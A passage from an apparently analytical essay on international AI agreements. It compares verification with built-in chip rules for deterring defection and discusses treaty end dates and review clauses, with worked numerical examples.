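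Designers can do little about how much governments want to win, but they can affect how far ahead the first defector gets. In the model, among agreements that reduce the risk of catastrophe equally well, the most stable is the one that least raises the first defector's chance of winning. This favours verification over built-in rules, although built-in rules look stricter. Under verification, a country can drop its own restraints the same day the other side's reports stop, so the cheat's chance of winning stays near 50 percent. Under built-in rules, if one side has secretly found a way to disable the rules in its chips, the other side is still bound by them and may need months to catch up. Suppose the cheat's chance is 55 percent under verification and 80 percent under built-in rules. If the threshold for defecting is 74 percent, verification holds and the built-in rules fail.

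Aarne and Petrie allow for an exception. If breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive strategic advantage, even a quick response from the other side would come too late, and only rules that block the forbidden computation would help. In April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible. They also point out that verification leaves huge amounts of computing power unrestricted, so if verification collapsed, a sudden and very dangerous race could follow.

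The numbers depend on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the 10 percent case would drop from 74 to about 68 percent. The running example fits the original assumption because the loser's utility is 0. The even split is worth 3.70 and victory 4, so *V* is only 1.08. With a 10 percent risk of a catastrophe as bad as defeat, racing is worth at most 3.6, so even a power certain to win would keep the deal. Aarne and Petrie recognise that such results are too optimistic, since a power that far ahead could defect and then slow down to make its AI safer.

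That weakness matters most once a leader has emerged. Good monitoring can stop a surprise breach from turning even odds into a large lead, but it cannot remove an existing lead. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a power with an 80 percent chance of winning might still join an agreement. By their formula, with *V* at 1.5, it would join only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 17 percent, or if the other side offered more than an equal share.

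### End dates and review clauses

Governments could also limit how long a deal lasts. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements and found that the typical one has an end date, as do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80 percent of the economic ones. She notes that this fits poorly with the common belief that states make their commitments credible by tying their own hands.

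Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that an end date works as insurance, because states may refuse to sign at all if they expect events to change what an agreement is worth to them. She predicts that states use finite terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are more burdensome. She reports that the random sample strongly supported these predictions. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* contends that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate also significantly affects how long their agreements last.

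The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows the appeal of a limited term. It gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their dominant shares for good, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. A limited term with a later renegotiation let both sides sign. Some evidence suggests that end dates also speed up negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that bargaining took twice as long for agreements without an end date as for short-term agreements, including those with an end date. But end dates may be more common on easier subjects, so the clause itself may save less time than this suggests.

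For AI, Moorhouse suggests a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest near the end of that period. Governments that don't yet understand what they are dividing would then risk less by signing. He points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. The review was optional, and the treaty did not lapse after 30 years.

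When terms do lapse, the new ones follow the new balance of power. Suppose two powers are equally likely to become the favourite, and their even split expires after one of them has done so but before any of the 10,000 units arrive. If they then bargain as equals, dividing the surplus evenly, they get the following (my arithmetic, rounded).

| Favourite's chance of winning at the end date | Favourite's new share (units) | Other side's new share (units) | Guaranteed sum worth as much to each side at signing (units) |
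|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,990 | 3,010 | 4,590 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,050 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

With an end date, the parties lose little if the race is still somewhat open when the date arrives, but nearly everything if a leader has already won. If the favourite can dictate the new terms, the loss comes much sooner, and when its chance of winning is 90 percent, the guaranteed sum is only about 160 units. The insurance Koremenos describes protects a state from being stuck in a bad bargain, and here that state is the future leader. An early sharing deal is supposed to insure the trailing party, but an end date would remove that protection when the party needed it.

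Moorhouse also warns that the parties may race to improve their bargaining positions before the review date, which may unravel the original deal. With equal bargaining, a power that raises its chance from 50 to 60 percent just before the deadline gains about 110 units. Going from 90 to 95 percent gains it about 1,160, and the other side loses the same amount. A review held while the odds are close should therefore provoke less racing than one held when one side is already well ahead. But nobody can reliably set such a date in advance, because nobody knows how far AI will have progressed by then.

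The default if talks fail matters as much as the review date. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, the trailing party can refuse a worse share, and a leader that dislikes the result has to break the deal openly. If the old terms lapse, the leader can escape them by waiting. For deals that private parties might make about their future wealth, Moorhouse suggests they could let a future AI model they agree on cancel a deal that was foolish on the facts known at signing. Between states, such a clause would correct real mistakes, but it would also give a leader a respectable way to argue that an equal split was a mistake.
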